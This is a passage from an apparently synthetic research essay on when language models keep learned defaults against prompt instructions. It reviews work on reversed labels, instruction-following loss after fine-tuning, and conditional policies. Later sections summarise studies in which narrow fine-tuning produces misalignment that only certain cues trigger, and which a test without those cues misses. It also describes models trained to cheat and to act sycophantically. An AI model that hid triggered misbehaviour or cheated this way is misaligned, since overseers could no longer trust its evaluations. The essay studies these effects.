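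| Features used | Dominant feature right | Conflict cases | Overall at 95% alignment | Overall at 50% alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant only | 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Both, with the dominant feature at 2.94 nats | 99.3% | 35.0% | 96.1% | 67.2% |
| Both, with the dominant feature at 1.47 nats | 96.0% | 62.8% | 94.3% | 79.4% |
| Weaker only | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The first and third networks differ by only 0.7 points at 95% alignment, which is about the standard error of a score based on 1,000 examples. At 50% alignment they differ by 29 points. The difference is also clear on the conflict set, where one network gets every case wrong and the other gets most of them right.

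The second network misclassifies almost two-thirds of the conflict cases, although its resistance to weaker signals is justified at 95% alignment. Halving the dominant feature's weight would raise accuracy by 12 points at 50% alignment but lower it by almost two points if alignment stayed at 95%.

Measuring A and C makes it possible to calculate where one network overtakes another. Alignment must be above about 94% for the network that uses only the dominant feature to be more accurate than the third network. This threshold is much higher than the 85% break-even point against the network that uses only the weaker feature, because the third network also benefits from the dominant feature.

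To build a conflict set, someone must already suspect which feature is dominant. For example, a set that tests for reliance on backgrounds won't reveal reliance on image brightness. The calculation also assumes that A and C stay the same when the alignment changes. This may not hold on Waterbirds, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that unfamiliar backgrounds can themselves lower accuracy.

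## Do language models carry learned defaults to new prompts?

A language model predicts the next token of a text, so it can act as a classifier when prompted for a label. Its learned default may be an answer, such as calling a cheerful review "positive", or a general behavior, such as writing in English or refusing dangerous requests. The weaker signal can also be an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, which affect the model's activations without changing its weights. We can therefore ask whether a prompt can override a default from earlier training, and whether further training can create a default so strong that later prompts can't override it.

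### Prompt examples that contradict word meanings

A language model given a few labelled examples in a prompt can often label a new input in the same way, an ability known as in-context learning. Flipping the labels puts the examples in conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a prompt might list several film reviews, with every favourable one labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", and then ask for the label of a new review. The examples support the reversed label, while the meaning of the words supports the ordinary one.

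In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave several families of models prompts with reversed labels, using 16 examples per class. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score close to zero. Reversing every label lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override word meanings.

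They also found that instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks phrased as instructions, strengthened the default. When the examples in the prompt had reversed labels, Google's PaLM models often followed them, and their accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%. The instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though the fine-tuning data contained none.

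Later work on small models is less clear-cut. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot learn reversed labels from a few examples. The paper's main measure counts answers that match both the true label and its reversal. No answer can match both, so the measure would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight ordinary examples and 47.4% after eight reversed ones. On sentiment tasks, one reversed example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. Eight reversed examples therefore cancelled the learned default but did not get the model to adopt the reversed labels, though a longer prompt might have had more effect.

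Whether a language model overrides its learned defaults depends on the task as well as the model's size. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned reversed labels on some tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to reverse sentiment labels than to adopt a new persona.

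Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two competing signals separately in four Qwen3 models, using prompts with twelve examples. They defined the margin as the log-probability of the label that the examples support, minus that of the other label. If the examples contribute E nats and the word meanings M nats, the margin is E + M with ordinary labels and E − M with reversed ones. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore E, and half the difference is M:

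| Weights in the model | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, reversed labels | Examples (E) | Word meaning (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The default grew stronger with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster, so preference shifted gradually towards the reversed label within this family. The largest model favoured that label by 1.05 nats on average, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74.

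Any two margins can be split this way, so the table doesn't prove that the two signals simply add up. Invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" have no relevant meaning, so their margin should equal E if the signals do add up. In the largest model it was 2.43 nats, well below 3.90, so the examples had more influence when the labels were familiar words. Gao and Gao found that copying familiar words involves more attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text.

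They also removed attention heads one at a time. Some heads reduced the influence of word meaning, and their combined effect rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. A large model that follows reversed labels therefore still has its default but outweighs it, as expected under the second view. In an instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-weight model, both E and M were about two and a half times as large, but their ratio barely changed.

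### Training on prompts where two behaviours agree

An instruction can also override most, but not all, of a model's default behavior, including a default created by fine-tuning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, always without a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message). Acceptance rose from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered acceptance to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model given the same prompt. When told to accept harmful requests, the original model accepted 76.1%.

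That training taught the model something new, whereas Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible…*, asked whether a default can form even when the model already behaves the way it is being trained to. Their design resembles the two-by-two conflict test. They fine-tuned a model on prompts where following the instruction and following a fixed habit give the same answer, then tested it on prompts where the two differ. The model, usually a production Qwen model with 235 billion weights, followed the instructions before training. If it followed the habit instead of the instruction on the test prompts after training, they called the change "transfer".

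In one experiment, every training prompt told the model to respond according to its metadata and included the tag "lang: English". The test prompts had the tag "lang: Spanish". After training, the model answered these in English too. Other settings gave mixed results:

| Training prompts ask for | Test prompts ask for | Possible habit | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, by a tag | Spanish | Always use English | Yes |
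| Spanish, by a tag | English | Always use Spanish | No |
| English, French or German, by a tag | Spanish | Use one of the three | No |
| English, British English or Scottish English, by a tag | Spanish | Always use English | Yes |
| Childlike writing, by a number below 0.9 | Academic writing, by a number above 0.9 | Always write like a child | Yes |
| A mention of elephants | A mention of cats | Always mention elephants | No |
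| A mention of plants | A mention of animals | Always mention plants | Yes |

A model might ignore instructions simply because it had lost its abilities. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a switch to the habit as transfer only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They later judged this too lenient, because their version of MMLU asked for a single number as the answer. They then also required the model to keep more than 90% of its original performance on Olympiads, a test of reasoning, and on FollowBench, a test of following instructions. Their main conclusions stayed the same.

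The training method strongly affected how often transfer occurred. Off-policy fine-tuning, which trains a model on text written by another model, caused it most often. Self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs, and reinforcement learning, in which it trains on rewards, caused it less often. Self-distillation looked more effective under the stricter condition because it did less damage to other abilities. In the off-policy runs, the model that wrote the training text would itself have followed the instructions on the test prompts, so the trained model acquired a behavior that neither model had previously shown on those prompts.

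Transfer was most common with flags, where the prompt contains a rule for two cases and a short marker selects one. In the formality experiment, the rule was to write like a seven-year-old if x was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, and training used only values below 0.9. Transfer became much less likely when Xu and colleagues converted such prompts into direct requests, so that the training prompt never included the alternative. Self-distillation in particular worked better with flags than with direct requests.

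Varied training behaviour had the opposite effect in the experiment with three languages. A model that has to answer in English, French or German needs the tag to choose between them, and it still followed the tag when the tag specified Spanish. Training on three varieties of English did not keep the model following the instruction in this way, presumably because one habit can produce passable answers in all three. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples didn't help much either. Even when they made up 90% of the training data, transfer usually needed fewer of the original examples than before.

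Larger models were more prone to transfer than smaller ones in the same family, which surprised the researchers. They caution that learning rate and model size may interact. When they repeated some runs with different random seeds, the number of training steps before transfer could vary several-fold.

### Why an unused instruction can lose its influence

Xu and colleagues offer regularisation, the pressure towards small weights, as a possible explanation. Suppose a positive score means childlike writing, and the score is b + wf, where f is 1 if the number is below 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With b = −3 and w = 6, the score is 3 when f is 1 and −3 when f is 0, so the model writes like a child only when the number is below 0.9. If f is always 1 in training, the data determine only the sum b + w. Among pairs that add up to 3, a penalty on squared weights is smallest at b = w = 1.5. The score is then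 1.5 even when f is 0, so the model writes like a child whatever the number is.

This resembles a classifier trained without conflict cases, where nothing in the data penalises ignoring the weaker feature. But it doesn't explain why the model stops reading the flag sooner than it loses other unused abilities, most of which survived. Xu and colleagues also considered whether the habit improves the model's fit to the training text, but that cannot explain transfer under self-distillation, where the model's own outputs are the target. They doubt that any short theory would predict all their results.

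A reader of the study proposed the simpler explanation that off-policy training may weaken instruction-following in general, and that transfer is one symptom. The reader cited an experiment in which another Qwen model became worse at following instructions after training on its own outputs. Those outputs are fixed, so they start close to the model's behaviour but become less like it as training changes the weights. If this explanation is right, mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples would not help, because those are also off-policy. The explanation would not account for transfer under reinforcement learning, but it fits the finding that such transfer was rarer.

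Xu and colleagues replied that transfer was common at a learning rate of 0.00005, where scores on a general instruction-following test did not suggest a wide decline. They conceded that some runs at high learning rates were worse than ideal, and they adopted the stricter condition as a result of the exchange. They also report that about ten examples from a benchmark often restored a model's performance on it while the new habit remained.

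The contrast between English and Spanish fits the objection fairly well. A model that merely stopped reading the tag would probably fall back on English, its most practised language. It would then seem to have learned a habit after training in English, and to be obeying the tag after training in Spanish. Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the model saw far more English in pretraining, although they find this explanation unsatisfying. The formality results are harder to explain this way. A model that ignored instructions would write in its usual style, but the trained model wrote like a seven-year-old, which is very unlikely to have been its default before training.

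Training for a practical purpose can produce a similar language habit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek when the question was in Greek. The original models had never done so in 1,000 attempts. The fine-tuned models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, but they followed an explicit request to reason in English less than half the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which they followed that request by 9.1 percentage points.

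### Defaults that stay with their context

Other experiments produced behaviour that depended heavily on a cue in the prompt. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt says "Distribution: A" and refuses when it says "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. The training set had 1,500 transcripts, covering 375 questions with every combination of label and character. After training, the model began about half its answers as Alice and half as Bob.

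The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Both labels had the same kind of questions, and the original model could answer about 65% of them, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the failure on B. Training on B instead had the opposite result.

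They explain this by treating the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, or rules for responding. Let w_i be the weight of policy i, r_i its average reward on the training prompts, and r̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. If the weights come from a softmax, gradient ascent changes the logit behind each weight at the rate

w_i · (r_i − r̄).

On prompts labelled A, Alice earns rewards and Bob earns none, so training raises Alice's weight and lowers Bob's until the model almost always answers as Alice. Behaviour on prompts labelled B doesn't affect these weights. The preference for Alice carries over to every prompt, so the model also tends to refuse on B, as Alice does. A default can therefore spread to every prompt even when the success that training rewarded is limited to one label.

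The same happened with twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six labels and refused under the rest. After training on labels A, D and F, the model scored roughly 60% on those and zero on the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to its own cutoff year. After the initial fine-tuning, 78% of answers followed the policy that stopped at 2024. After training on 2025 questions, 81% followed the 2025 policy, and after training on 2026 questions, 96% followed the 2026 policy. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 remained zero because no policy in the mixture answered them. Barzdukas and colleagues built these conditions into their models, so the experiments show that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises by itself.

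Models can learn less deliberate conditions during ordinary fine-tuning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave none when asked about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

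Fine-tuning on a mix of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. With a system prompt that required answers as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% at only 20% insecure code. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also left misaligned behaviour that code-related cues could trigger and that a test without those cues would miss.

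OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) examined a default that researchers hoped would generalize. Midtraining comes between pretraining on general text and the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The researchers midtrained one model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that choose well-behaved actions. A second model received the same amount of text about AI systems that misbehave, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

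On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the three models ranked as expected. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly further from that material. In chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. When the models were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that using different documents, using more of them, or introducing them earlier in training might have a more lasting effect.

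### What makes a default spread

These experiments suggest that a default spreads more easily when the model can fit the training data without using the cue that separates old prompts from new ones. The English tag never changed, so the model could ignore it without making more errors in training. In the recipe data, by contrast, fish distinguished poisonous dishes from harmless ones, and a model that ignored fish could not have learned both. The language tags varied in the experiment with English, French and German, which similarly encouraged that model to use them. Conflict cases encourage a classifier to use a core feature in the same way.

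Inoculation prompting is an exception to this pattern. In every training example that demonstrates an unwanted behaviour, developers add an instruction to the prompt requesting that behaviour, then remove the instruction after training. The instruction never varies in training, yet the behaviour often fails to spread to prompts without it. Anthropic attributes this to weaker pressure to learn, since training has little left to change if the instruction already makes the model misbehave. Consistent with this, the instructions that most strongly elicited the behaviour before training tended to work best.

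Xu and colleagues' results don't fit that explanation well, since their models also showed the trained behaviour beforehand, in the off-policy examples at least 95% of the time. They tested inoculation on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to cheat on its tasks. An ordinary inoculation prompt substantially reduced later cheating, but a meaningless string did not. An instruction written as a flag worked no better than no instruction, but inoculation worked again when they reworded the flag in the test prompt. Much may therefore depend on how closely the new prompt resembles the training prompt in form, as well as on what it asks for. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a prompt similar in form to the training prompt, even one with the opposite meaning, could bring the unwanted behaviour back after inoculation.

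How much a learned behaviour spreads to other prompts also depends on the system prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far the average activations under each prompt were from those with no system prompt, which they treated as the model's default persona. After training, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under others. This gap tended to be larger for prompts further from the default, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

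Zhao and colleagues then trained a model with a "playful" prompt to respond as it would without one, which brought the two sets of activations much closer together. When they later trained sycophancy under a system prompt, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. Matching the playful prompt to other personas also narrowed the gap, but by less. This is evidence that closeness to the default helps cause a learned habit to spread to other prompts. It might also explain why a habit learned under a short tag spreads so readily, since a tag changes the context very little, though they did not test tags.

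In separate experiments, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits, and the improvement spread to tests of deception, harmful advice and health, even when training covered only one domain. Distance alone doesn't explain these results. A behaviour may spread further when a model practises it than when it reads about it, but the experiments differed in many other ways. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relationship between how strongly a model learned a persona in its training domain and how far the persona spread. Changing the training settings usually reduced both. Updating only the final three layers could preserve the learning without the unsafe spread.

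The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to different checkpoints from one pretraining run, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. Training order can also change how long a default lasts. According to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), later harmless fine-tuning can erase a trained behaviour, but the behaviour survived better if midtraining had come first.

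### Where the comparison with classifiers is weak

A weaker feature in a classifier is only evidence about the right label, so the classifier may be right to override it, whereas an instruction often determines what the right answer is. A tag that asks for Spanish makes a Spanish answer correct even if 99% of earlier prompts asked for English, so a model that ignores the tag is wrong however rare the tag is. Reversed labels are more ambiguous, because a user who supplies them may have made a mistake. Hermann and colleagues calculated how much resistance would be optimal for artificial data, but researchers cannot do the same for language models because nobody knows how often each cue and behaviour occurred together in pretraining.

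The explanations for resistance apply only partly here. Xu and colleagues' models followed the instructions before fine-tuning, which rules out the explanation that they had never learned to use them. The tag may still be present in the activations but have too little influence on the answer, or the model may have stopped extracting it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require probes or activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. Zhao and colleagues used patching on some of their own models. Behaviours that stayed with their training prompt depended more on activations at the system prompt, while those that spread to other prompts depended more on activations at the tokens that introduce every answer.

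Finally, a language model can represent a rule such as "refuse unless the label is A", and training can change how often the model uses the rule without changing the rule itself. A single rating per feature, as in the Redwood study, cannot describe this, because the same cue leads to opposite behaviour under different policies. The prompt can also change which feature matters from one input to the next, whereas a linear classifier's feature weights stay fixed after training.
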